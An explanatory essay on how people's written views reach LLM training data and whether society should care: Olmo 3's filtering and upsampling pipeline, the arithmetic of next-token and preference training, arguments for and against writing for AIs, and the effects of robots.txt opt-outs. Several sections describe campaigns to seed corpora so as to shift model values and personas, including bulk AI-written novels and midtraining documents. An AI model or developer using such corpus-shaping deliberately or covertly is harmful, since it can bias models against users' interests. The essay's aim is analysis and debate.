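# Whose views go into AI training data, and whether it should matter to society

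## How written views reach an AI model, and what it means to represent them

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers train a model by adjusting it until it predicts well on an enormous collection of text, called the training corpus. People wrote much of this text for other people to read, in encyclopedia entries, court rulings, software manuals and forum arguments. The views in it may therefore affect what the assistant tells its users.

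People draw different conclusions from this. Some think individuals should get their own views into the data, while others think society has a stake in the make-up of the whole collection. Still others think the collection is the wrong thing to worry about, since developers reshape the model afterwards. Much of the disagreement depends on how written views reach a model, so this section starts with one opinion and the places where it can get lost.

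### From an opinion to a corpus

A shopkeeper thinks her town should not close its high street to cars. If she only tells her customers, her words won't be in any corpus. If she writes it in a letter to her sister, developers will most likely never see it. At this stage, she chooses where to express her view, but within limits. Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023) point out in *Representation in AI Evaluations* that text from the web comes overwhelmingly from wealthier people with internet access.

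Suppose she posts on a public forum. Other people then decide whether her post can end up in training data. The forum's owner can put the page behind a login, or ask crawlers (programs that copy web pages in bulk) to stay away. Common Crawl, a foundation whose copies of the web many developers start from, may or may not fetch the page. She will probably never hear about any of this. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, call people in her position "data subjects" and stress that many of them contribute without agreeing to it or even knowing.

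Many developers do not disclose the next steps, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of developing an open family of models. The developers began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots. They used simple rules to remove spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages without English text. A post in Welsh, for example, would be removed whatever it argued. This step, called filtering, left 38.8 billion documents, a cut of 84.6 percent.

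The team then removed duplicates. Removing exact copies reduced the pool to 12.8 billion documents, and removing near-copies, while keeping the most recent version from each cluster, reduced it to 9.8 billion. A last pass cut repeated passages inside documents and left 9.7 billion. Deduplication affects how opinions are represented. If two thousand people paste the same protest letter onto two thousand pages, the corpus ends up with roughly one copy, whereas it can keep all two thousand letters if each person writes their own.

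The developers then deliberately reintroduced some repetition. Ettinger and colleagues sorted the web pages into 24 topics and, within each topic, into 20 tiers of "quality". An automatic classifier scored the pages. It had been trained to distinguish examples of high quality, mainly explanatory answers and chats with AI assistants, from ordinary web text. In the team's illustration, the bottom 40 percent of pages are removed and the top 5 percent appear seven times. Giving some documents extra weight is called upsampling. The shopkeeper's post might appear seven times or not at all, depending on how much it reads like a helpful explanation.

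To set each topic's share, the team trained many tiny models on different blends, tested them on a suite of benchmarks, estimated how the blend affects the scores, and picked the blend with the best predicted result. That blend has a much larger share of science, mathematics and software than the web does. "Politics" is one of the 24 topics, and its share was set the same way. Nothing in the published recipe suggests that anyone considered the balance of opinion when setting it, but the model still learns from whatever balance results. The recipe for *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a family of small models meant to run on people's own devices, similarly keeps only English text and uses a selection method that shifts the data toward a set of benchmark-like targets.

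The remaining text goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Olmo 3's pretraining used about 5.9 trillion tokens. A token is the unit of text a model reads and predicts, roughly three quarters of an English word. Web pages made up about three quarters of the total, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together made up 0.04 percent.

A shorter stage called midtraining follows, on smaller and more selected data. Olmo 3's midtraining mix contained 100 billion tokens, well over half of them synthetic, meaning written or rewritten by a model or a program. Part of the mix consists of Reddit threads on academic subjects that another model had turned into multiple-choice questions, a process that presumably preserves facts better than arguments.

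The result is a base model, which continues documents. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, it learns to produce the kind of answers that raters or other models ranked above alternatives. Some developers first train a reward model to score answers, then use those scores to train the main model. The shopkeeper has no part in this stage. Hired annotators rank the answers, and as Ziems and colleagues note, whoever employs them often chooses which values to reward.

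### What next-token prediction learns

Suppose the question "Should the town close the high street to cars?" appears in 100 documents of a corpus, followed by answer A (yes) in 80 of them and answer B (no) in the other 20. What does a base model learn to predict?

Say the model gives probability p to A and 1 − p to B. For every document, training charges a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually came next. Averaged over the 100 documents, the penalty is

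L(p) = −0.8 ln p − 0.2 ln(1 − p).

Setting the slope to zero gives 0.8/p = 0.2/(1 − p), and so p = 0.8. Betting 95 percent on the majority answer costs 0.64, an even split costs 0.69, and the true proportions cost 0.50. Training therefore pushes the model toward the frequencies themselves. It does not push it toward the most popular answer, or toward some average of the two. Draw a hundred answers from the ideal base model and about twenty will be B. (If a developer sets the program to print only the likeliest answer every time, B never appears, although the model has learned it perfectly well.)

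In general, the ideal predicted probability of a token after a given passage is the number of times the passage occurs followed by that token, divided by the number of times the passage occurs (Izzo, 2026, *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*). Supervised fine-tuning uses the same penalty, as *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) notes in passing, so the proportions among the example answers matter there too.

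Real models only approximate this. Izzo compared the predictions of the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion adjustable parameters, with actual counts in their corpus. For a fifth of the sampled passages, shifting about half a percent of the probability would have made the two match. But among passages that occur at least ten thousand times, the more open the continuation, the worse the 12-billion-parameter model matched the counts (a rank correlation of 0.81). The match was better for longer passages. Contested questions may also be poorly matched, since text about them can continue in more than one direction, but this is a guess, because Izzo's badly fitted examples are mostly scraps of code and markup and the models are small by present standards.

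The model mostly does not memorise passages that occur only once or twice, and relies instead on what it has learned from related text. So the shopkeeper's post adds a little to the evidence about how people finish similar sentences, but is unlikely to be stored as an entry that someone can look up later.

The 80 to 20 split is an average over contexts, but a model's predictions depend on the particular context. Suppose 25 of the 100 documents come from a shopkeepers' forum, where 18 answer no and 7 answer yes, and the other 75 split 2 no and 73 yes. The totals are still 80 yes and 20 no. After text that looks like the forum, however, the best prediction is 72 percent no, and elsewhere it is 97 percent yes. A view that is rare in the corpus as a whole can therefore be the expected one in a particular context. Language has the same effect, and so does genre, since a council report and an angry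 comment continue differently.

The supposed speaker is perhaps the most important piece of context. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses the word persona for the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, and argues that a model would learn them because inferring the speaker makes the text easier to predict. Some months earlier, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) had applied this idea to assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that pretraining yields a model that can simulate a vast range of characters, and that post-training refines one of them, "the Assistant", whose lines the model then predicts in every conversation. If that is right, what matters to a user is the answer the model predicts this character would give, rather than the 80 or 72 percent figure, and fragments of many people's writing went into the character. How far this account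 holds is an open question. In a shorter statement of the idea, Anthropic's *persona selection model*, the company acknowledges that it may fit assistants less well as post-training becomes longer and more intensive.

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) gives the standard result for preference training methods that maximise a reward while penalising drift from the base model. In the ideal case, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β grows as developers weaken the penalty. If raters slightly prefer B in the earlier 80 to 20 question, so that its reward is 0.1 higher, B rises from 20 percent to about 40 percent when β is 10 and to 97 percent when β is 50. A slight majority among the raters is enough to produce that reward gap.

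The formula also limits what post-training can do. It multiplies the probabilities the base model already assigns, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero, and one with very low probability needs strong pressure to appear. Post-training can overturn the majority view in a corpus, but it has to work with what the corpus supplied. How this works in experiments is a separate question.

### Knowing a view, voicing it, favouring it

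People arguing about whether a model "has" some view tend to conflate three different things, each of which can be tested. The verbs below are shorthand for what a model outputs.

A model recognises a view if it can pick out which of two answers expresses it. It can voice the view if it produces a faithful version on request. It favours the view if its answers lean that way when nobody has specified a side. Dierking and colleagues measured all three on everyday dilemmas, such as those that set individual choice against loyalty to a group. They stress that a model may lean heavily one way by default and still follow instructions to argue the other. They also found that training a model hard toward one side eventually weakened its ability to argue the opposite side when instructed, or even to recognise it.

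In current assistants, voicing a view is very different from favouring it. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) put 220 contested questions to six models. All six argued whichever side they were assigned at nearly full strength. They differed when a user leaned one way on a policy question and asked for help thinking it through. Three mostly went along with the user, Grok 4.6 pushed toward its own side, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer gave no verdict in about 88 percent of replies. A model that gives no verdict by default may still have a firm lean, or hardly any. When the researchers forced a choice, Muse took a strong position on 73 percent of the policy questions and Sonnet on 4 percent.

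*POW* (2025), a study of the political positions that models are willing to express, found that later models tend to start further to the left and more liberal, but the range of positions they will express has grown. Critics who say models have become more slanted and those who say they have become more open can therefore both be right.

Voicing also needs a stricter test than it usually gets. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a changed answer shows only that the model responds to the request, and the new answer could still be a caricature. One would have to ask shopkeepers to find out whether the shopkeeper would recognise her own case in the model's version.

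### What "representative" can mean

People who want better training data often say it should be representative. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the word through more than a century of use and conclude that it usually needs further explanation. At least four of the meanings they describe matter here.

Representing a population sometimes means being typical of it. In 1929 Helen and Robert Lynd published *Middletown*, a study of Muncie, Indiana, which readers took as a portrait of America. The Lynds had picked the town partly for its homogeneous, native-born population, which they admitted was unusual, and they left Black pupils' answers out of their survey of schoolchildren. Their picture of a typical town drew heavily on an ideal of what America was.

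To represent a population sometimes means to reproduce its proportions in miniature. The Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer proposed sampling of this kind to his colleagues in 1895, and some of them thought it dangerous to replace a full count with a calculation. No sample can match the population's proportions in every respect, so somebody has to choose which ones matter.

Representation can also mean including enough of every relevant group or view, whatever its share. In politics, it often means that the people concerned, or someone acting on their behalf, take part in decisions.

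One corpus can pass one of these tests and fail the next. If a developer draws Portuguese-language web pages at random, the sample will reflect the proportions of the Portuguese-language web. Bergman and colleagues discuss a very similar case, involving data for testing a hate speech detector, and expect Brazilian text to swamp the rest, leaving too little from Angola or Mozambique to learn how people there use the language. (Usage varies by country; *bicha* means a queue in Portugal but is a slur in Brazil.) Adding enough African Portuguese text would fix the coverage but distort the proportions. With either sample, the developer still hasn't asked Portuguese speakers in places like Luanda what they think of the plan.

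Views can be represented in proportion to the people who hold them or to the documents that express them. In a crawl, someone with ten thousand posts has ten thousand times the weight of someone with one, and someone who never posts has none. Even a dataset that perfectly matched the web would therefore represent a country's population poorly.

The same senses of representation apply to a model's outputs. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes models that present the whole spectrum of reasonable answers, models that can be steered to reflect a given perspective faithfully, and models whose answers match the distribution in some population. Because these are goals for a model's behaviour, a developer might pursue any of them in post-training even if the corpus is lopsided, and a carefully balanced corpus doesn't guarantee that the model will meet them.

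Counting also goes wrong when text about a group stands in for text by that group. Chasalow and Levy give an example from American farming. From the 1860s, volunteer crop reporters, chosen for their judgement, estimated the harvest across their whole district. In the 1920s, after problems with accuracy, officials began asking farmers for figures only on their own farms. The farmers were now examples rather than spokespeople, so for the first time it mattered whether they resembled other farmers.

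A corpus contains text by members of a group and text about them, usually without labelling which is which. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, found that one common blocklist flags mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people. This finding is about mentions, so the writer of a flagged sentence might be a transgender woman, her doctor, or a columnist who disapproves of her. Removing each one's text would change the corpus in a different way.

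A model can learn about a group's views from text that others write about the group. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model was trained on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin speaking. Description alone can therefore teach a model how someone talks. Similarly, a model could learn to speak for shopkeepers from what planners have written about them, and it would then represent shopkeepers as fairly as the planners did.

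Two questions remain, and answering one does not settle the other. The first is what the shopkeeper has reason to want. She might want future models to have information about her view, to state it well when asked, to favour it unprompted, or not to be trained on her writing. The second is what her society has reason to care about, which might be the proportions of the corpus, its coverage, who decides what it contains, or only how the finished assistant behaves.

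## People who want their own views in the data, and people who want theirs left out

At her most ambitious, the shopkeeper could try to make future AI systems support her views, or at least treat them seriously. A few well-known writers think people like her should try. Some website owners instead want their content left out of the training data, and tell developers not to crawl their sites.

### The argument for writing oneself in

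The idea owes most to Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who has followed language models closely since their early days. In *You Should Write More Online* (2024), Gwern argued that people who stop publishing out of fear are erasing their own facts, values, preferences and goals from future models. He would pay to have his website included in training corpora. He also puts source code online with long explanations of why he wrote it that way, hoping that later models will do better at the jobs he gives them.

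Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, presented the idea to newspaper readers in *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening* (2025). He reports using language models at least ten times as often as Google and expects many others to do the same. If they do, a writer who shifts a model's answer even slightly reaches everyone who asks it that question.

Leaving out the more speculative hopes, the argument is roughly this:

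1. AI systems will inform or make a growing share of the decisions that affect people.
2. What these systems know and favour comes partly from text that people publish.
3. Publishing text is cheap.
4. So anyone who could publish, and doesn't, gives up influence that would have cost them little.

The first three claims are empirical. Number 1 is a forecast. Number 2 is true, but "partly" could mean a little or a lot. Number 3 is true for someone with free time, an internet connection and nothing to fear from being identified. The conclusion also assumes that one person's extra text would noticeably change a system's behaviour, and that the change would last through later stages of training and into later generations of models. These assumptions are empirical too, and most of the dispute is about them. Whether people have good reason to want such influence is a question of values that experiments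 can't settle.

Gwern expects the influence to last because developers increasingly train models on text that earlier models wrote, so whatever gets in early could carry forward. Dan Kagan-Kans, in The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening* (2025), describes the choice as one between influence that compounds and influence that dilutes. Adam Scholl, an alignment researcher he interviewed, thinks what remains after dilution would be "rather uninspiring". The premise about synthetic text is sound, as Olmo 3's midtraining mix showed, but it doesn't establish that one person's opinion survives the rewriting.

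Cowen and Gwern also hope that models will preserve something of the people whose writing they are trained on, though the argument about influence doesn't depend on this. Cowen points out that even famous thinkers are mostly forgotten, and suggests that people could learn what a great-grandparent thought by asking a model trained on that person's work. Gwern goes further and imagines future systems reconstructing individuals from their writing.

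In a later essay, *Writing for LLMs So They Listen*, Gwern offers advice that he labels as speculation. Pages should be plain, public and easy to copy. Writers should avoid politics and current news, which other people will cover to excess, and record what nobody else can, such as odd experiences, failures and preferences that would surprise people who know them. They should say that an answer is wrong before quoting it, because a model predicts text in order and otherwise learns to predict the error before it reaches the correction. Gwern also suspects that fiction influences models less than nonfiction does. Models have learned a great deal about Harry Potter, for example, but they never recommend magical travel to someone who is late for work.

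His ideal document is a farmer's account of how he built a fence and what broke along the way, written in an African language with almost no presence online. Olmo 3's English-only filter would have removed it at the first stage because of its language, which is part of what makes it valuable.

### Alexander's objections

In *Writing For The AIs* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), Scott Alexander considers the same hopes and is mostly unconvinced. He grants that models already refer people to his old posts, but he expects this to be useful for only a few years, until models can review the evidence on a topic as well as he can.

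On persuasion, his test case is an essay defending atheism. Would a model trained on it be more likely to favour atheism? He thinks not, because companies regard religion as too sensitive to leave to the corpus and will train the model to be neutral. Even where a company has no policy on religion, the traits it does train for can bring religious leanings with them. (Alexander's example is that training for helpfulness seems to draw models toward Buddhism.)

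How far later training overrides a corpus is a question for experiments, but the objection applies mainly to subjects a company has thought about. A company can train a model to be neutral on religion, but it is unlikely to have a policy on the shopkeeper's high street. Even a neutral model has to state the case for atheism when somebody asks, so a good essay might improve how the model presents the view without making the model favour it.

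If later training doesn't settle the matter, however, Alexander sees a dilemma. If the model takes something like a weighted average of everything in its corpus, his essay will have almost no effect next to millennia of religious writing. If the model reasons through the question itself, a very capable one will go far beyond anything the essay could add. Writing for AI makes sense only if there is a middle case in which a good essay still has influence, and he asks what theory of how AI systems form their views would produce one.

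A model's predictions depend heavily on context, as the shopkeepers' forum showed, and the corpus has very little text for some contexts. The first half of the dilemma ignores this by averaging over the whole corpus. The arithmetic below shows how much difference context makes.

The second half is a strong reason to think a system doesn't need people's arguments, but a weak reason to think it doesn't need their testimony. If a system reasoned better than any human, it could presumably work out every argument for atheism unaided. But it couldn't work out how much money the shopkeeper took on the Saturday when the council tried the closure, or how her older customers got home, because those facts have to be observed. Much the same is true of preferences that differ from what one would guess about a person.

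Readers made two further points in the comments that Alexander collected at Astral Codex Ten. One was that good explainers rely on experience that nobody has written down, so models may not replace them as soon as he expects. The other was that a superhuman system has to start out less capable than people, and human writing could matter while it is learning, even if that writing is useless to it later. The second point gives a reason to think a system would learn from human writing, but it doesn't show that the writing's influence would last once the system had outgrown it.

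Alexander's remaining objection would apply even if writing for AI worked perfectly. As he understands liberalism, people should agree on a foundation of freedom, fairness, education and mutually beneficial trade, and then build whatever lives they like. An AI that cared enough to consult him would already need that foundation, and if his writing shifted its views on anything else, he would be imposing his tastes on people who haven't been born. He asks whether he should get a vote if everyone in the year 3000 wants to abolish love, or be allowed to stop his descendants from writing bad poetry. And if a future AI did hold an election among the living and the dead, he doubts that a whole writing career would be the best way to vote, since a short list of moral opinions would do.

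The scruple against adding one's views to training data seems right for anyone who wants models to favour her tastes unprompted. It applies less to someone who wants them to contain a record that people like her existed and of what they cared about. Her descendants can ignore that record, as they can ignore a letter in an archive. Models will also express some default attitude to love and poetry anyway, and if everyone with this scruple leaves their views out, that default will come from everyone else.

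Some of what Gwern wants doesn't require training data. A person who wants help suited to her own work can write down her methods and preferences and give the file to an existing model. She knows the model will have the file, she can correct it at any time, and nobody else has to see it. But a skill that a model learned from her published essays may never surface for a stranger who doesn't know to ask for it. A stronger form of this argument is that people should record nearly everything that happens on and around their computers, including meetings and messages, and let a model search the record. Such a record would be an attractive target for hackers and governments. It would also affect only the conversations of the person who keeps it, so it wouldn't influence anyone else.

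### How much of a corpus one person can write

A million words is about a dozen books, or roughly 1.3 million tokens. Olmo 3's pretraining corpus had 5.93 trillion tokens. If someone wrote a million words and all of them passed the filters, she would account for one token in 4.6 million. If all her pages were in the top quality tier and the developers repeated each of them seven times, her share would rise to about one in 650,000. Alexander's comparison to a drop in the ocean is therefore fair for one writer's share of the whole corpus.

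Against a single topic the result can be very different. Ettinger and colleagues drew on a web pool of 8.14 trillion tokens in 9.67 billion documents, an average of about 840 tokens each. With documents of that length, and no repetition, a writer's share of all the text on a topic would be:

| Other documents on the topic | One essay of 2,000 words | A million words |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 84% |
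| 30,000 | 0.01% | 4.9% |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | 0.015% |

If a topic has only 300 documents, one essay is a noticeable share of them, and one determined person could write most of them. Gwern says his own essay on writing for language models is probably a nontrivial percentage of everything online about that exact subject.

A share of the text on a topic does not give an equal share of influence, because a model also draws on text about related topics. A model asked about one town's high street, for example, will draw on what people have written about high streets everywhere. People also gain less from influencing a model on rare topics, because fewer people ask about them. The questions on which people most want to sway a model, such as abortion or immigration, are in the bottom row of the table or below it.

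The shopkeeper may be in a better position than Alexander. Perhaps only a few hundred pages discuss closing her street, and the people who ask about it will live with the decision. Her page could matter even if no model is trained on it, because an assistant might find it when searching the web before answering.

An essay can also add to the training data when other people write about it. The software engineer Sean Goedecke observes in *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans* that models learn from far more text about influential posts than from the posts themselves. His example is "glue work", a phrase for the under-rewarded coordination that holds a team together. Tanya Reilly popularised it in a talk, and other people took it up in their own posts and forum threads. When Goedecke asked GPT-5 about coordination work, it used the phrase at once. Deduplication won't remove these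 discussions, since each person writes something new. But because they depend on human readers, writers who already have an audience are at an advantage.

Goedecke agrees with Alexander that writing to shape a model's personality is pointless, and expects companies to control that. He only wants models to pass his ideas on. He also rejects Cowen's suggestion that writers should be nice to AI systems in case the systems treat them well in return. Cowen calls this conjecture, and nothing about how training works makes it likely, just as praising Google on a web page doesn't raise the page in Google's results.

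### When everyone writes more

The case for writing is based on what one person would gain if everyone else's output stayed the same. If many people take the advice, much of that gain disappears.

In the earlier example, 80 of the 100 documents about the high street were for closing it and 20 were against. If the opponents double their output, they have 40 documents out of 120, and their share rises from 20 to 33 percent. If the supporters then double theirs, the count is 160 to 40 and the opponents are back at 20 percent. Everyone has written twice as much, and the ideal prediction is the same as at the start. In general, a writer's share is w/(w + W), where w is the amount she writes and W is the amount everybody else writes, so multiplying both by the same number doesn't change her share.

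Developers' budgets further limit the influence people can gain by writing more. Olmo 3's mix of 5.93 trillion tokens came from a pool of 9.31 trillion. If the public doubled the pool and the budget stayed the same, the developers would discard a larger share of it, and the selection would depend more on their quality classifier. Some of the influence people hoped to gain would go to whoever designed the classifier.

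The effort still helps people who start with nothing in the data, and their accounts may contain things that no existing document does. A hundred shopkeepers describing a hundred different streets would add more to a corpus than one shopkeeper posting a hundred times, whatever happened to each view's share of the data. But there is no reason to think that everyone would contribute equally, since people with time, confidence and good English can increase their output more easily than others.

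In an interview that Kagan-Kans quotes, Gwern likened writing online to voting, with tokens as the currency that a model recognises. Kagan-Kans uses the comparison to defend small contributions: people vote without expecting to change the result, because they think it right to make their wishes known. But unlike an election, which gives each voter one ballot, a corpus doesn't limit how much one person can contribute, and anyone with a language model and some money can now produce millions of words.

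### Organised campaigns

Aaron Silverbook has tried this openly. He worried that models learn from fiction how an AI should behave, and that most fiction about AI ends badly. In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, he guessed that a training set held about a trillion words, of which perhaps a billion were in stories about AI, with 700 million showing it misbehaving and 300 million showing it behaving well. Since a model could write a 100,000-word novel for a few dollars, he reckoned he could double the amount of fiction about well-behaved AI for about $7,000. The grants programme of Alexander's blog gave him $5,000.

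Silverbook delivered 5,000 novels that retell old plots now out of copyright. In one example from his progress report, *Silicon Morality Plays*, Huckleberry Finn acquires a helpful AI companion who does not turn evil. If each novel ran to the planned length, they came to 500 million words, only 0.05 percent of a trillion-word corpus. But fiction about AI is so rare that, by his own guesses, adding the novels would raise the share of it in which the AI behaves well from 30 to 53 percent.

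The novels will probably not reach any major model. Silverbook released them as a downloadable archive, which ordinary web crawls are unlikely to collect as text, so a developer would likely have to choose to use them. Gwern expects developers to get better at spotting and discarding bulk AI writing, and warns that publishing it could give someone a reputation for spam.

A second set contained 40,000 shorter stories about angelic beings who are unfailingly helpful to humanity. The plan was to train a model on the stories and then tell it that it was one of these beings. According to *Special Persona Training*, Silverbook's report on the result, the research group Geodesic found a mildly positive effect. But dense, repetitive statements that the beings are always good seemed to work better than the stories, and Silverbook became more pessimistic about fiction as a method.

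Animal-welfare advocates also want their views in the data. Anima International's *Aligning AI to Animal Welfare* suggests that the last chance to influence how animals fare in the far future may come when AI systems take over training their successors. Volunteers add sourced passages about animal welfare to Wikipedia articles on companies. One website lets visitors generate stories in which AI systems protect animals, and its organisers hope to offer these stories to developers.

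In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested such documents by training a small open model on about 3,000 of them. These were model-written institutional reports and similar texts that never told the reader to care about animals, but described successful organisations that routinely took animals' welfare into account. The trained model scored 77 percent on 26 questions about situations involving animals. A model trained on questions and compassionate answers with similar content scored 40 percent, but it had learned from far fewer relevant tokens (0.19 million against 5.12 million), which may explain some of the gap. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 samples of unrelated instruction training.

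The documents in this experiment made up an entire extra stage of training. If they were mixed into Olmo 3's pretraining corpus, their 5.12 million tokens would be about one token in every 1.2 million. The result should mainly encourage advocates who can persuade a developer to adopt their documents and protect the effect afterwards. It gives little reason to expect the same effect from posting 3,000 documents online.

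All these groups announce what they are doing. Covert campaigns, including those of governments, raise further problems.

### Reasons to stay out

Many people don't want to be in the data, and some of their reasons, such as lack of consent, have nothing to do with whether their views would count. A person who answered a question on a forum in 2009 agreed to help a stranger, but could not have agreed to train a commercial product that did not yet exist. Even someone who likes the result might object to not having been asked.

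Another reason is income. Goedecke, who is happy for models to repeat his ideas, concedes that the advice is wrong for people who write for money, since readers may not pay for something when a chatbot offers a reasonable imitation for free. EU law gives copyright holders some control. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) explains that anyone with lawful access to a work may mine it for data unless the rightholder has reserved that use in a machine-readable form, and that the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to respect such reservations. Rightholders who want their work left out must therefore opt out.

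Gwern reports that language models can recognise comments he posted anonymously. Being recognised is a minor nuisance for a famous essayist, but could be dangerous for someone who has written under a false name about an illness, an abusive partner or a government. Developers' privacy filters target other risks. For Olmo 3's collection of academic PDFs, Ettinger and colleagues asked whether each type of document was meant for the public, and removed 4.9 percent of the remaining pool because it contained things like identity numbers or details linking a private person to a home or a medical history. An anonymous opinion on a public page would pass such a test, though its style may identify the author.

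Some people would like to be forgotten. Kagan-Kans takes Gwern's hope of reconstruction seriously and argues that anyone who dreads being brought back by a machine must not write for one. Because anything public may end up in a corpus, that person would have to stop writing altogether.

Consent is more complicated when knowledge belongs to a group. If one member of a community publishes a ceremonial story or a remedy, the whole community loses control of it, whatever that member agreed to. Often an outsider, perhaps an anthropologist who died long ago, wrote the text, and a university owns the page where it appears. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE Principles, which hold that data about Indigenous peoples should benefit them collectively and remain under their authority. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, applied similar ideas when it built speech-recognition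 tools from recordings that Māori speakers donated, and kept control of the recordings instead of handing them to outside companies.

Gwern names undocumented and non-Western cultures among the subjects most lacking in writing, and by his argument their members have more to gain from publishing than almost anyone. That may be true if they want outsiders' models to know about them. But a community that wants its children to speak its language, on terms it sets, might reasonably prefer to have its own small model and for large models to know less about it.

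### Who opts out, and who is left

Websites that don't want their text used for AI training usually say so in robots.txt, a plain text file that lists what named crawlers may not copy. Compliance is voluntary. Only the site's owner controls the file, so people who post on someone else's forum cannot use it to withdraw their posts.

Refusals spread quickly after August 2023, when OpenAI said its crawler would obey robots.txt files. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data, examined the websites behind three widely used corpora. Lawenda cites its finding that 26.5 percent of the 2,000 sites that supplied the most tokens had restrictive rules, compared with 3.4 percent of sites sampled at random.

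Later measurements show the same gap between big sites and ordinary ones. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked the million most visited websites in September 2025 and found that 25.2 percent of the top thousand fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 10.6 percent of the whole million. In October 2026 Lawenda crawled 3.4 million sites with Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German addresses, most of them little-known, and found that between 0.7 and 3.8 percent opted out, depending on the country. However, *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) cites earlier work that found a small but growing number of sites explicitly inviting AI crawlers in.

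Many of these refusals are a company's default setting rather than the site owner's decision. Lawenda compared each file with the templates of companies that host websites and online shops to see who had written it. Defaults accounted for 78 percent of opt-outs in the Czech Republic and 71 percent in Slovakia, but only 15 to 20 percent in the other three countries. When a company switched the opt-out on for its customers, 60 to 95 percent of their sites had it, compared with at most 2.1 percent when customers had to switch it on themselves. Lawenda calls this "delegated consent". Most of the sites that do not opt out are presumably on default settings too, which casts doubt on whether their owners consented.

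Opting out also achieves less than people may expect. Among sites that used robots.txt to refuse AI crawlers by name, only 18 percent in Hungary and 53 percent in Poland also blocked Common Crawl, so developers could still get the other sites' pages from its copies. Blocking a crawler also doesn't remove the copies it has already made. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that more than 20 percent of the tokens collected before 2024 for FineWeb-Edu, a popular corpus of educational pages, came from pages that their sites had closed to Common Crawl by August 2025. Some publishers block crawlers as a step in a negotiation. The *Wall Street Journal*, *Le Monde* and several others blocked most AI crawlers but admitted those of OpenAI, with which they had licensing deals.

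Some kinds of sites refuse more often than others, so one person's refusal can affect other people. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied 3,668 news outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated. Fifty-eight percent of the outlets rated politically neutral refused OpenAI's crawler, compared with 19.6 percent of those rated left-leaning and 4.1 percent of those rated right-leaning. Refusal rates also varied with accuracy, from 55.4 percent of outlets with high factual standards to 3.7 percent of those with low ones.

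Suppose neutral, left-leaning and right-leaning outlets each published a third of the news, and that within each group the outlets that block crawlers published as much, on average, as those that don't. A crawler that obeyed every refusal would collect a corpus that was 19 percent neutral, 37 percent left-leaning and 44 percent right-leaning, even though no outlet had changed its output or opinions.

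Real corpora have moved in roughly this direction, though it is hard to say how much blocking contributed. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the 2020 and 2025 portions of FineWeb, a large corpus made from Common Crawl, and found that outlets with high factual standards had fallen from 0.46 to 0.26 percent of tokens. The share of hyperpartisan content had grown by 29 percent on the right and 19 percent on the left. But the web also changed in other ways over those five years, and their measure of educational quality rose slightly. Developers can also reweight the text they collect, or pay for text they can't otherwise get.

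Still, a newspaper that blocks crawlers can keep out its own reporting but not partisan commentary about it on other sites. The people it interviewed had no say in the decision. The shopkeeper may well have had no say either, if she made her case against the closure on her shop's website and the hosting company had already blocked crawlers.

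## The case for giving all of society a fair share of the corpus

The shopkeeper may have good reasons to want future models to know her case against closing the high street, but that doesn't mean developers owe it to her. A car dealer has reasons to want models to recommend his cars, and nobody thinks developers owe him that. To show that she is entitled to influence, she needs an argument that works equally well for people she disagrees with. Any rule that reserved part of the corpus for her views would also reserve part of it for the cyclists' views.

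People have offered four arguments for a fair share. They appeal to the power models have over people's lives, the work people put into the data, the harm of lacking words for one's experience, and the benefit to everybody of hearing many views. Each would justify a different share, and some justify something other than a share, although writers tend to call all of it "fair". Fairness in machine learning raises the same problem. Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, treats fairness as a placeholder for several egalitarian ideals, and notes that some measures of it are mathematically impossible to satisfy together except in rare cases.

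### A say for everyone a model affects

Suppose a councillor asks an assistant for a briefing on closing high streets to cars, and the briefing leaves out deliveries. The omission may harm a shopkeeper even if she has never used an assistant. An old principle supports giving her some influence. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in the Codex of Justinian that what touches all alike needs the approval of all. In the modern version, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it.

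Robert Dahl, a political scientist, thought that giving a say to everyone affected by a decision was probably the best general principle anyone would find for deciding whom a democracy should include. He recognized that, under this principle, Latin Americans might be entitled to vote in American elections, because American politics affects them, and people who pay more tax might deserve more say. *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (Goodin, 2007) concludes, in Fung and Gray's summary, that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them.

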